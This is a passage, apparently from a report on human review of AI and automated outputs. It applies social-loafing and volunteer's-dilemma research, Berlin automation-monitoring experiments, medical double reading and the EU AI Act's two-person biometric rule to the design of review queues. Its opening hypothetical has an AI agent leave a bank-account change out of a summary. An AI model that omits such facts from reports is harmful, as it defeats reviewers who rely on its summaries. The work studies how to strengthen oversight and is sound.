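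### When reviewers miss the same errors

All these joint figures depend on the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently, but often they don't. If an AI agent leaves a change of bank account out of its summary, two employees who read that summary cannot catch the error from it, and adding ten more readers would not help.

Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to every reviewer in this way. A lone reviewer who catches 70% of all errors therefore catches 87.5% of the visible ones. Adding a second reviewer who works just as hard raises joint detection to 79%, compared with 91% if misses were independent, and adding more reviewers can't raise it above 80%. The pair catches 75% if t is 0.22 but only 65% if t is 0.61, which is less than one reviewer catches alone. The break-even exponent falls to 0.44, from 0.63 with independent misses. If two reviewers always missed exactly the same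 errors, any loss of effort would make the pair worse than a lone reviewer.

Engineers who estimate human error in hazardous industries already allow for dependence between people's errors. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that each level has its own equation for the chance that one failure follows another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses what two successive failures have in common, and in its newer model it also considers how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. A colleague's approval shown on a reviewer's screen would be such a change.

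Whether people miss the same error seems to depend on how visible it is. *Errors in visual search* describes experiments in which people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look could well have found them. They missed hard-to-see targets more consistently, and drawing attention to those targets helped to some extent. In the insurer's queue, a second reviewer should help catch errors missed through lapses of attention, but errors that the screen obscures need a better screen.

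Shared blind spots also make it hard to tell whether diffusion of responsibility caused a particular accident. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that nobody caught the problem partly because so many people were checking. But a mistake in a drawing they all relied on could produce the same result even if each reviewer worked as hard as they would alone.

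### The volunteer's dilemma

Latané's law treats people as responding to pressure, while economists and some sociologists treat them as guessing what others will do. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits a whole group. He connected the game's worst outcome, in which nobody acts, with Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility.

In the game, N people decide at the same time whether to act. Acting costs c. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c, so those who act get b − c and the rest get b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. A person alone will always act, but in a group each person would prefer that somebody else did. In a review queue, acting could mean taking an awkward payment from the pool, or doing a thorough check that a colleague might also do.

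The usual solution supposes that everyone abstains with the same probability, q, and that nobody could gain by behaving differently. For that to hold, acting and abstaining must pay equally well. Acting pays b − c for certain. Abstaining pays b unless the other N − 1 people all abstain too, so on average it pays b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that all N people abstain is q multiplied by itself N times:

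q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose a person who acts gives up a tenth of the benefit. With two people, each abstains 10% of the time and both abstain 1% of the time. With ten people, each abstains about 77% of the time and all ten abstain about 7.7% of the time. As the group grows further, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10%.

Latané's law with t below 1 and independent decisions implies the opposite for large groups, that someone will almost certainly act. The difference comes from how quickly each person's chance of acting falls as the group grows. In this example, the drop from one person to two corresponds to a t of 0.15, and the drop from ten people to a hundred corresponds to 0.99, so no single exponent fits the volunteer's dilemma. In large groups, each person's chance of acting is almost inversely proportional to group size, which corresponds to a t close to 1. Under Latané's law,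 adding people stops helping when t reaches 1.

The game also treats effort as all or nothing, whereas a reviewer can check more or less carefully. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team whose members each choose how carefully to monitor a system and all suffer a penalty if an error escapes. Individuals again miss more as the team grows, and the team as a whole does better only if a 1% rise in a person's miss rate reduces the marginal cost of their care by more than 1%. Suppose the cost of care is proportional to 1/m − 1, where m is the chance of missing an error. Someone who would miss 30% of errors alone then misses 45% in a pair. The pair jointly misses 20%, which is still better than one person alone, but free-riding removes about half of the improvement a second reviewer could have made.

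### What larger groups do in experiments

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But rounds in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the theory.

*Application*, a statistical tutorial, refits their data. In its fitted model, people volunteer 67% of the time in pairs and 20% of the time in groups of twelve, compared with 75% and 12% in the theoretical solution. The fitted rates imply that nobody volunteers in 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve, compared with 6% and 22% in the theoretical solution.

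Goeree and colleagues explain the discrepancy by adding noise to the model of people's decisions. Players usually pick the option that pays more but sometimes don't, which moves the rate of volunteering towards 50%. In a large group, where the theory predicts very few volunteers, the noise adds some, making it more likely that the group gets the one it needs.

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much bigger groups. Each of the 648 participants played once, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8 euros for volunteering. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of 15, and 21% in a group of 103, for which the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost and more than half at the higher. Only four groups had more than 15 members, so the result for very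 large groups needs repeating, but individual willingness to volunteer clearly did not fall in proportion to group size.

Neither experiment shows whether people who hold back have stopped caring or are waiting for someone else. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect*, separated these two explanations by letting people choose when to help. A participant in the role of victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. When there was one bystander, 61% chose to help at once, compared with 11% when there were four. The share who would never help rose only from 25% to 35%. Most of those who held back were still willing to help if nobody else did, and Campos-Mercade concludes that they were free-riding on one another.

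Even so, victims got help 75% of the time with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of the participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to be made up only of such people. Likewise, the insurer's employees might all hesitate over an awkward payment in the pool, but one of them would probably still take it.

Research on emergencies supports the same conclusion. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed the data in Latané and Nida's 1981 review to measure how often victims got help from at least one person. When bystanders knew about one another but could not see or talk to each other, groups helped 89% of the time and lone bystanders 82%. Latané and Nida had reported no significant difference because a small arithmetic error had raised the figure for lone bystanders to 84%. In these studies, help also became more likely as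 groups grew.

Each group in that comparison, however, was a single participant who believed that others were present, and the 89% comes from combining individual rates with a formula that assumes independent decisions. If real bystanders tend to hesitate over the same emergencies, the true figure would be lower. Stalder's analysis of three studies of online requests for help is more persuasive, because two of them used real groups, and in all three, larger groups were more likely to include at least one person who helped.

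When bystanders could see or talk to one another, Stalder found no correlation between group size and the victim's chance of help, and in a simple comparison, victims were more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group. People who watch others do nothing may decide that nothing is wrong. The insurer therefore has a reason to prefer blinded review to a system in which reviewers see each other's approvals, although the studies with and without contact between bystanders may have differed in other ways too.

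In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 surveillance videos of real arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders each. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for instance by holding an aggressor back or calming someone with a gesture, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The videos came from inner-city districts with many bars, where drink may have made people bolder, and Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each individual was less likely to help in a crowd. The result is therefore compatible with the bystander effect, but it shows that at least one person can still be likely to help when the crowd is large.

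These findings give some reason to expect that someone will claim a payment from the pool, because employees can see that it is unclaimed, just as bystanders can see a street fight. The findings are much weaker evidence about the check of the payment, because an error stays hidden until someone looks for it.

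## When several reviewers check the same item

If Latané's law applies anywhere in an oversight queue, it should apply to redundant review, because only one reviewer needs to catch each error. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have run a series of experiments in which people check an automated system's decisions either alone or in pairs.

### Pairs watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), put 36 people, nearly all of them students, in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The participants had to do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, open and close valves to change the coolant, and monitor an automated system, all at the same time. The system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and announced how it would respond. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure.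 If they opened nothing within five seconds, the case disappeared and another soon replaced it, so skipping a check took no effort.

Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others did the arithmetic and the valves alone but shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition. The experimenters told them that only the team's result would count. If either partner spotted an error, both would get credit, but neither would see what the other had checked.

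People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while each person in a pair checked 85. This 25% drop corresponds to a t of 0.41. At least one partner in each pair checked 125 diagnoses on average, 11% more than one person alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

The automated system made no mistakes in that experiment, so researchers could measure how often people checked but not how many failures they caught. Cymek measured both in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which describes two further experiments. Paired participants who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer failures. The 25% drop gives almost the same exponent, 0.42. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

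Other pairs in the 2018 experiments expected feedback on their individual performance. Individually, they monitored the system and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and each pair together did better. Because the feedback was due only after the experiment, expecting it was enough to produce this effect. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported a similar comparison with 46 people. In that study, the prospect of individual feedback reduced the loss, a weaker result than the complete recovery in 2018.

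An exponent of about 0.4 is well above the values for shouting, rope pulling and tipping, even though the participants were again choosing how hard to work. This may be because the monitoring competed with two other jobs that each participant had to do alone. The insurer could easily put its employees in much the same position as the Berlin pairs who expected no individual feedback. This would happen if two employees approved each large payment between their other duties and their manager looked only at the errors that both missed.

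### Did the partners miss the same failures?

Reduced effort can cause two people together to find no more failures than one, even if their misses are independent, so this result doesn't prove that they miss the same failures. Suppose a person working alone finds 89% of failures, and each partner in a pair finds 25% fewer, or 67%. If their misses are independent, both partners miss a given failure about one time in nine, so the pair also finds 89%.

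When monitors are less capable, a pair should find more failures than one monitor working alone. For example, if a lone monitor finds 70% of failures, each partner finds 52.5% and the pair together finds 77%. If a lone monitor finds 95%, the pair finds only 92%. These differences are small enough that a laboratory experiment could easily miss them.

The 2016 experiment allows a more direct test, because Cymek and colleagues published the counts for individuals and pairs. People checked 78% of diagnoses when working alone and 59% when working in a pair. If partners skipped diagnoses independently, pairs would have covered 83%, or about 119 out of 144, counting a diagnosis as covered if at least one partner checked it. They covered 125, slightly more than expected by chance, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

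If each partner had worked as hard as a person alone, the pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Loafing therefore removed about half of what a second person could have added. The other half, a gain of 11%, may have been real. If the 36 participants were split evenly between the conditions, there were only nine pairs, too few to show that the gain was due to chance.

The pairs' advantage also shrank during the 48-minute session. Pairs clearly outperformed people working alone for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more as they gained practice, while people in pairs checked slightly less, and the gap almost closed. An operator who tests a new pairing for its first hour could therefore underestimate t for the months that follow, although nobody has measured whether the decline continues.

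Flight simulator studies had similar results but provide weaker evidence about the cause. In two studies published in 2000 and 2001, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals. They measured errors of omission (failing to act because the automation has not alerted them to a problem) and errors of commission (following an automated instruction that is wrong). The crews did no better than individuals. Cymek points out that neither study recorded how much each person monitored the system, so the crew members may have relied on each other, or both may have trusted the same faulty instrument. The insurer would need different remedies for those two problems.

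### One reviewer after another

In many queues, the second reviewer starts after the first has finished. Cymek tested this arrangement in 2024 with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F in images of visual noise that resembled mammograms in texture. They moved a small window over each blurred image to sharpen it, so the software could record how much of the image they had looked at and for how long. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

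In the blinded version, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were making the first of two inspections, and 21 believed they were making the second. Everyone saw the same 320 images, 10% of which contained a target. Paired participants knew that their partner would not see their marks and that only the combined result would count. Cymek expected people in both positions to loaf because their individual work was hidden and duplicated.

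Inspectors in pairs did not search less than people working alone. First inspectors, second inspectors and people working alone all uncovered between 87% and 89% of the image area and took about the same time. Out of nine targets in each block of 80 images, people working alone found 3.58, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10. These individual differences were in the opposite direction from loafing, but they were not statistically significant. Pairs together found 6.38 targets, almost 80% more than one person working alone.

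The experiment was large enough to detect only big differences between individuals, so it can't rule out an exponent as small as the 0.14 from the shouting experiment. But even substantial loafing would probably have left these pairs ahead, because someone who finds only 40% of targets alone leaves many for a partner to find. At that rate, the pair's advantage disappears only when the exponent reaches about 0.83.

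The difficulty of the search may also explain why nobody relaxed. People who suspect they are missing things have less reason to think a partner makes their own search unnecessary. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) describes an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which participants listed uses for an object, either individually or as anonymous members of a group of nine. People in the group listed fewer uses for a knife, which has many obvious ones, but for a detached doorknob they listed as many as people whose work the experimenters could identify.

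But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In 2022 Cymek and Manzey had participants check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, and again found no loafing in either position when checking was sequential and blinded. Participants in the parallel experiments were also doing three tasks, yet they checked a quarter less. N was two in every case, so Latané's formula doesn't explain why t should be about 0.4 when partners check at the same time and close to zero when they check one after the other. To show whether timing makes the difference, an experiment would have to give both kinds of pair the same task.

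Pairs also raised more false alarms, because either partner could add one. They marked three harmless spots as targets over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. At the insurer, a false alarm means that a reviewer delays a sound payment. Where that delay matters as much as a missed error, a second reviewer may not be worth adding, even if both work hard.

### When the second reviewer sees the first one's findings

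Most approval software shows the second reviewer that a colleague has already approved the request. Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, imitated this by showing second inspectors the marks of a fictitious partner. Cymek scripted the partner to find every target in the first three blocks, with no false alarms, and then miss all nine in the last block, as a reliable colleague might after becoming tired or distracted.

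First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image, people working alone spent 7.6 and second inspectors spent 7.0. The difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people working alone. Second inspectors spent 21% less time than first inspectors but only 8% less than people working alone. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors seems to have come from first inspectors taking extra care, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks.

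Latané's formula predicts the same loss of effort for both inspectors, since each is one of two people facing the same demand. His fuller theory, in which strong partners reduce the demand, better fits the second inspectors, who had watched their partners perform perfectly for most of the session. But it doesn't explain why a first inspector would work harder than someone inspecting alone. That extra effort depends more on who will see the work than on how many people share it.

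Second inspectors were partly aware of what they were doing. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they gave an average rating of 5.2, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek suggests that second inspectors may have made a deliberate choice or adopted "a quick-check mentality". If so, an operator may be able to change the inspectors' behaviour by explaining what the second check is for.

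The pairs still found far more targets than individuals. The table compares their results with what would be expected if the partners' misses were independent, given how well each partner did individually. The 2016 figures are for diagnoses checked, and the 2024 figures are for targets found.

| Experiment | One person alone | Pair, if misses were independent | Pair, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
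| Parallel checks of a chemical plant (2016) | 78% | 83% | 87% |
| Blinded image search (2024) | 40% | 73% | 71% |
| Nonblinded image search, last block (2024) | 36% | 63% | 67% |

Assuming independence predicts all three joint results to within about four percentage points. The two image searches are a limited test of independence because the partners' computers were not connected and Cymek combined their scores afterwards. The nonblinded search is limited further because its second inspectors had responded to an almost perfect scripted partner, but Cymek paired their results with those of real first inspectors, who found fewer than half the targets. Someone who followed a real first inspector would have seen more mistakes and might have searched harder.

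Other experiments support that possibility. Cymek describes a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs in which participants checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. Participants spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was very reliable, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable. In simulated inspections of copper parts, telling people that their partner was highly experienced made no difference to how many defects they found. They could see that the partner had caught only 66% of the defects, and what they saw seems to have influenced them more than the partner's reputation.

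The 2022 chemical quality checks produced the largest drop. Second inspectors who saw the decisions of a highly reliable partner made far fewer checks and missed more defects. They did not spend the saved time on their other task. Cymek suggests that a heavy workload makes people more willing to rely on a partner, which would explain why the drop was so much smaller among people who only searched images. Even in the 2022 study, pairs caught more defects than people working alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) also found that people detected fewer defects when a robot inspected first.

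These findings are a particular concern for the insurer because errors are rare in its queue, so even an employee who approves everything unread is nearly always right. The second reviewer sees a long run of correct approvals and may conclude, as Cymek's second inspectors could, that the first reviewer hardly ever makes mistakes. The partner in the experiments earned that trust by finding targets, but a first reviewer in a real queue could earn it without checking anything.

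If the second reviewer does notice that the first is careless, their response depends on why they think the first is careless. Shepperd describes an experiment by Kerr in which participants pumped air with a partner. They worked less hard when a capable partner appeared to be leaving the work to them, apparently because they did not want to be taken advantage of. In experiments by Williams and Karau, people who thought their partner was incapable worked harder to compensate if they cared about the result. A reviewer might therefore cover for a struggling trainee but not for an experienced colleague who clicks through the queue.

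Blinding the second reviewer avoids all of these reactions, but it also loses the extra care that first inspectors took when they knew a colleague would see their marks. In Cymek's two experiments these effects roughly cancelled out, and pairs found about 70% of the targets in the last block when blinded and 67% when not. When reviewers have other work competing for their attention, as they did in the chemical quality checks, the choice matters more and the evidence favours blinding.

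### More than two reviewers

A comparison of one person with two can't reveal the shape of the curve, as Bunn's guard calculations showed. In the rope-pulling study that began this research, Latané and colleagues report that pairs pulled at 93% of their combined individual strength, groups of three at 85% and groups of eight at 49%. A t fitted to the pairs alone is about 0.10, which predicts 80% for groups of eight instead of 49%. Some of the shortfall came from poor coordination.

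Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, studied groups of two, four and eight and distinguished tasks by how a group's result depends on its members. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, everyone's output counts towards the total. In a conjunctive task the group does only as well as its weakest member, and in a disjunctive task it does as well as its strongest. Redundant review is close to a disjunctive task whenever a single rejection blocks an item, because only one reviewer needs to catch the problem.

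Kerr and Bruun's first experiment, with 189 students, found no relationship between group size and effort. They blamed a flaw in the procedure, and when they removed it in a second experiment with 73 people, motivation fell on both disjunctive and conjunctive tasks as groups grew. Each person's performance was identifiable at every group size, so anonymity does not explain the drop. Participants held back because they thought the group could succeed without them or would fail whatever they did. Kerr and Bruun call this free riding and distinguish it from social loafing.

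This result is hard to reconcile with the Berlin finding that individual feedback restored people's effort. If knowing who did what were enough to prevent free riding, it should have disappeared in Kerr and Bruun's groups too. One explanation is that being identifiable doesn't have the same effect as expecting someone to discuss your performance with you. Another is that feedback can overcome the temptation to rely on one partner but not on seven. The insurer's software already records who approved each payment, but given Kerr and Bruun's evidence, that record may not keep the members of a large panel working hard.

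Kerr and Bruun also found that on disjunctive tasks, less able members tried less hard than more able ones because they had little chance of affecting the group's result. Latané's formula assigns everyone in the group the same reduction. If Kerr and Bruun's finding carries over to review, an excellent reviewer paired with an average one could end up doing nearly all of the checking, and the team would lose most of its protection when the excellent reviewer went on leave.

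Another of Harkins and Petty's experiments used a task closer to review. Participants watched for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant, and the rest believed that each person had a different one. The experimenters also told some participants that their individual responses could be identified and others that their responses were anonymous. According to Shepperd, people made more errors only when their work was both anonymous and redundant. Identification therefore did work in a group of four, perhaps because each person's errors in spotting signals would be plain to see, whereas Kerr and Bruun measured physical effort by having people blow air.

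Experiments on judging written work seem especially relevant to reviewing AI outputs. In a 1977 study by Petty and colleagues, people evaluated a poem and an editorial. Shepperd lists it among the studies that found people put in less effort when they pool their work. This is evidence that the effect extends from physical effort to careful reading. But a poem contains no known errors, so the study can't show how many errors a person would miss when others share the task.

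Weldon and Mustari (1988), in *Felt dispensability in groups of coactors*, examined how shared responsibility and explicit anonymity affect mental effort. Latané's N reflects only how many people share responsibility, but an operator can vary anonymity separately. For example, two reviewers may share responsibility for a payment while the software attaches a name to each of their decisions, and a lone reviewer may be anonymous to the people who deal with the consequences.

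None of these experiments counted the errors people caught at several team sizes, so none can test whether the curve holds for review. A suitable study would give the same items, with known errors, to individuals and to teams of two, four and six, the sizes Latané and colleagues used in their first shouting experiment.

### Second readings in medicine

Hospitals have used redundant review for decades. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read the same mammograms. Cymek summarizes studies of this practice, which had mixed results. Some found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, one found no difference, and another found that the additional false alarms outweighed the benefit of detecting more cancers.

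Latané's law would predict a disappointing gain from a second reader if t were large. We would also expect one if the two radiologists missed the same faint tumours, or if they were already so accurate that little remained to be found. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not record how long each radiologist searched or separate the first reader's performance from the second's. Cymek therefore treats the idea that radiologists loaf as speculation.

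Cymek also cites a large screening study from the south of the Netherlands, which compared blinded and nonblinded double reading. Blinded reading detected marginally more cancers and produced slightly more false alarms. This matches her own experiments, where second inspectors who could see their partner's marks made very few false alarms. The pattern suggests that seeing the first reader's verdict makes a second reader more reluctant to add to it.

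The evidence on medicines comes mostly from staff reports. Before giving certain drugs, two nurses or doctors each work out the dose. In interview studies that Cymek describes, staff reported that double-checking could weaken individual responsibility and effort, that people skipped the second check when short of time, and that junior staff deferred to senior ones. People are poor judges of how much others influence them, as the students in the seizure experiment showed, so the interviews can't establish how common these problems are. But they do identify ways a record can end up with two signatures without two checks having taken place.

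Deference is a separate problem from diffusion. A junior nurse who carefully recalculates the dose, gets a different answer and then accepts the consultant's has deferred, not loafed. Individual feedback on how carefully the nurse checks would not solve this problem, but recording the nurse's answer before revealing the consultant's would at least preserve the disagreement. At the insurer, a trainee who approves payments after the team leader has approved them may also be deferring.

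Targets are also much rarer in medical practice than in the laboratory. They appeared in 10% of Cymek's images, but breast screening finds only three to five cancers in every thousand examinations, so a radiologist may go a whole day without seeing one. Radiologists should therefore be more tempted to relax and less likely to notice when a colleague has relaxed, but the hour-long sessions in Berlin can't show by how much.

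### Two people for a biometric match

European law already requires redundant review for one kind of AI output: remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by matching their face against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system of this kind may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they say they are, such as a phone's face lock. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

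When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, this requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so organisations should check the date in the version now in force.

Two verifiers could satisfy this rule but catch barely more false matches than one. Suppose each would catch 90% of false matches alone, and their misses are independent. At full effort, the two would catch 99% together. But if sharing the task reduced each one's performance as much as it did for the Berlin pairs, they would catch only about 90%, the same as one person. Trained verifiers may not behave like those students, but the example shows that much of the rule's value could depend on how an organisation manages the two people.

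The word "separately" in the Act could mean that people must check the match independently of the software or independently of each other. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, favour the second reading because they refer to separate verifications by different people. But separate verification is not necessarily blinded, and an organisation might conclude that the second officer can see the first officer's confirmation before making their own. If the software is usually right, the second officer will see a colleague who is almost always right, and second inspectors relaxed most in that condition.

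The recitals also say that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. Such logs would not show whether either person compared the faces before clicking "confirm". The evidence suggests that the second check is more likely to be genuine if the reviewers can't see each other's verdicts until both have decided, are told that they will receive individual results, and have no other urgent work at the same time. Of these measures, individual feedback has the strongest experimental support.

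Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is the only psychological bias that the Act names. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias. It contains no equivalent duty about relying on a human colleague, even though Article 14 creates pairs of colleagues who could rely on each other.

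Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should share it. Providers control the design of the software, but over-reliance also depends on motivation and on how an organisation arranges the work, which the deployer controls. Diffusion of responsibility likewise depends on both parties. A provider can build a screen that hides one verifier's decision from the other, but only the police force or airport that employs the two verifiers can decide how to assess them and what other work they do during a shift.

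A regulator would struggle to prove that a particular pair of verifiers had rubber-stamped a match. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that for many decisions, nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Biometric matching is easier to test than most decisions, because the deployer can submit photographs known to show two different people and count how often each verifier confirms the match.

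## When each reviewer has a separate slice

Having two people check every item is expensive, and in most queues each item goes to only one person. If the insurer assigns each payment to only one of its 50 employees, N is 1, and Latané's law predicts that each employee will check as carefully as they would with no colleagues.

Separate slices can at best prevent the rubber-stamping that comes from relying on colleagues. Reviewers may still check carelessly for other reasons. A person who approves a coding agent's commands is usually the only one looking at them, yet most of the testers in Anthropic's trial let the planted command through.

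### One payment or the team's error rate

The reasons Darley and Latané gave for bystanders holding back do not apply when each reviewer has a separate slice of the payments. Nobody else will look at that reviewer's payments, and if one turns out to be fraudulent, only that reviewer's name will be in the log.

But an employee may think about the team's results as well as the payment on the screen. Suppose each employee normally stops 70% of the faulty payments in their slice. If one of the 50 becomes careless and stops only 35%, the team's rate falls from 70% to 69.3%. In a team of 500, it would fall to 69.93%. The employee may conclude that one more miss hardly matters. If everyone reaches the same conclusion and becomes equally careless, the team's rate falls to 35%.

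A careless employee does the same harm in both teams. Someone who receives 20 faulty payments a month and stops 7 instead of 14 lets 7 more go out. So N is 1 for an employee who thinks about each customer, and 50 or 500 for one who thinks about the team's percentage.

Latané's theory is compatible with both, because N is the number of people a demand falls on, and a reviewer faces several demands at once. The demand to stop a particular payment if something is wrong with it falls on one person, while an e-mail asking the whole department to keep fraud losses down falls on 50. The theory doesn't predict which demand the reviewer will respond to.

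Shepperd discusses dividing a shared task as a cure for free riding. Shepherds who overgraze a common pasture have less reason to do so once each has a separate plot, because the damage stays on their own land. In an experiment by Yamagishi, students worked in groups of three for a shared reward but could leave and be rewarded for their own performance alone. The better performers were more likely to leave. If the insurer let employees choose between working in pairs and having their own slices, the careful ones might choose slices, leaving the careless ones to check each other's work.

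Some things cannot be divided this way. Shepperd's example is a river running through a community, where pollution in one stretch affects the rest. Separate slices divide the checking, but all the employees still share the insurer's reputation and standing with the regulator.

Choosing the right value of N matters a great deal here because there is no second reviewer to make up for lost effort. If N were 50 and t were 0.14, as in the shouting experiment, each employee would feel 58% of the demand. If detection is proportional to impact, as the earlier calculations assumed, each employee, and therefore the team, would stop 40% of faulty payments instead of 70%.

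### Giving people their own part of a task

Harkins and Petty's 1982 experiment with the divided television screen separates the two values of N. Errors rose only among people who both were anonymous and watched the same quadrant as others.

The people who were anonymous but had their own quadrant are the most informative for a queue with separate slices. Nobody could tell who had missed a signal, just as a manager who sees only the team's error rate cannot tell which reviewer missed a faulty payment. They still made few errors, which suggests that sharing an outcome is not enough to cause diffusion. However, this may not hold for a team of 500, where each reviewer is responsible for 0.2% of the payments rather than a quarter of the screen.

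Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, found a small loss of effort in a similar arrangement. About 100 students at the University of North Carolina made as many short words as they could from the letters of a longer one, and could stop whenever they liked. For some words they expected an individual score, and for others only an average score for their group of three. When all three members worked on the same word, students spent 15% less time on it and found 10% fewer answers than when they worked on a word individually.

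Barefoot and colleagues suspected that students were holding back because they expected their teammates to find the same answers. The researchers repeated the task with a different word for each member, such as MARBLE, RAMBLE and AMBLER, and told students that nobody else in the group had the same word. Students still spent less time when only the group's score counted, but the gap narrowed to 6% (451 seconds against 480). They did not give significantly fewer answers.

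In groups of three, the drop in time corresponds to a t of 0.15 when members shared a word and 0.06 when each had their own. Experiments with groups of three can't show whether t stays at 0.06 in much larger groups. If it does, an employee in a team of 50 would spend a fifth less time on each payment than someone working alone.

Something other than each student having a word of their own may have narrowed the gap. The same students had already practised the task, the words were new, and half of them could now win a three-dollar bonus. Barefoot and colleagues conclude in their summary that loafing did not depend on redundancy, but suggest in their discussion that it may have.

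Students who spent less time still found answers at the same rate, so they were stopping sooner rather than working more slowly. Similarly, a payment reviewer could read one supporting document carefully and skip the other two, which software that measures reading speed would not detect.

Another of the Navy-funded experiments is relevant to employees who have their own slice but also help with shared work. Pairs of students counted rapid tones they heard through headphones. When students did all of their counting either alone or with a partner, the shared counts were more accurate. But when each student counted some tones individually and others jointly with the partner, the average error was 0.42 tones on the individual count and 0.53 on the joint one. Barefoot and colleagues suggest that when attention is limited, people spend it on their individual task. If the insurer's employees had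 to give second opinions on colleagues' payments as well as handle their own slices, the second opinions would probably suffer.

### Being identified and being compared

When each reviewer has a separate slice, employers can usually trace each decision to one person, and this may do more to maintain reviewers' effort than the division of work does. In 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané tested how being identifiable affects effort. As in the 1979 experiment, students shouted less loudly when they believed others were shouting too.

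The experimenters then gave everyone an individual microphone and said they could now measure each person's volume on every trial. According to Shepperd, students shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone, in a pair or in a group of six, so t had dropped to about zero with N unchanged. The microphones always came in the second half of the session, so practice could explain part of the result, but only if it improved the group trials more than the solo ones.

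However, putting a name on each decision may not be enough. In a 1985 experiment by Harkins and Jackson, participants listed uses for a knife. The experimenters told some that their lists were identifiable and others that they were anonymous. They also told half of the participants that everyone had the same object and the other half, falsely, that each person had a different one. Identifiable participants worked harder than anonymous ones only if they thought everyone had the same object. If the objects had differed, nobody could have told whether ten uses was a good or a poor result.

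The insurer could easily create the same problem by having one employee handle motor claims and another handle property claims. The software would record who approved each payment, but four rejections a week may reflect diligent reviewing in one slice and careless reviewing in the other. Assigning payments at random or giving everyone seeded items of equal difficulty would make the slices comparable.

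Harkins and Jackson's result also conflicts with the idea that unique work is enough to keep people trying. Participants who believed they had different objects were contributing something nobody else could, yet they did not work hard. This may be because the tasks differ. Someone watching a quadrant either catches a signal or misses it, and a miss leaves a clear gap in the group's coverage. Nobody knows how many uses an object has, so a short list leaves no obvious gap. Reviewing payments resembles watching a quadrant, because each faulty payment either goes out or does not, but a reviewer who seldom learns about misses may be as unaware of gaps as someone listing uses for an object.

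Reviewers can also compare their own work with a standard. In another study that Shepperd describes, Szymanski and Harkins (1987) told some participants that they would learn how many uses an average student had listed the previous term. These participants listed more uses even when they believed that the experimenter could not identify their work. Privately showing reviewers their scores on seeded items next to the team's average might therefore help even if their manager never sees individual results.

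### What 78 studies found

In *Social Loafing*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies, Karau and Williams (1993) compared the effort of people working individually with that of people whose work was pooled. People working individually put in more effort, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). At that difference, the average person whose work was pooled put in less effort than about two thirds of those working individually.

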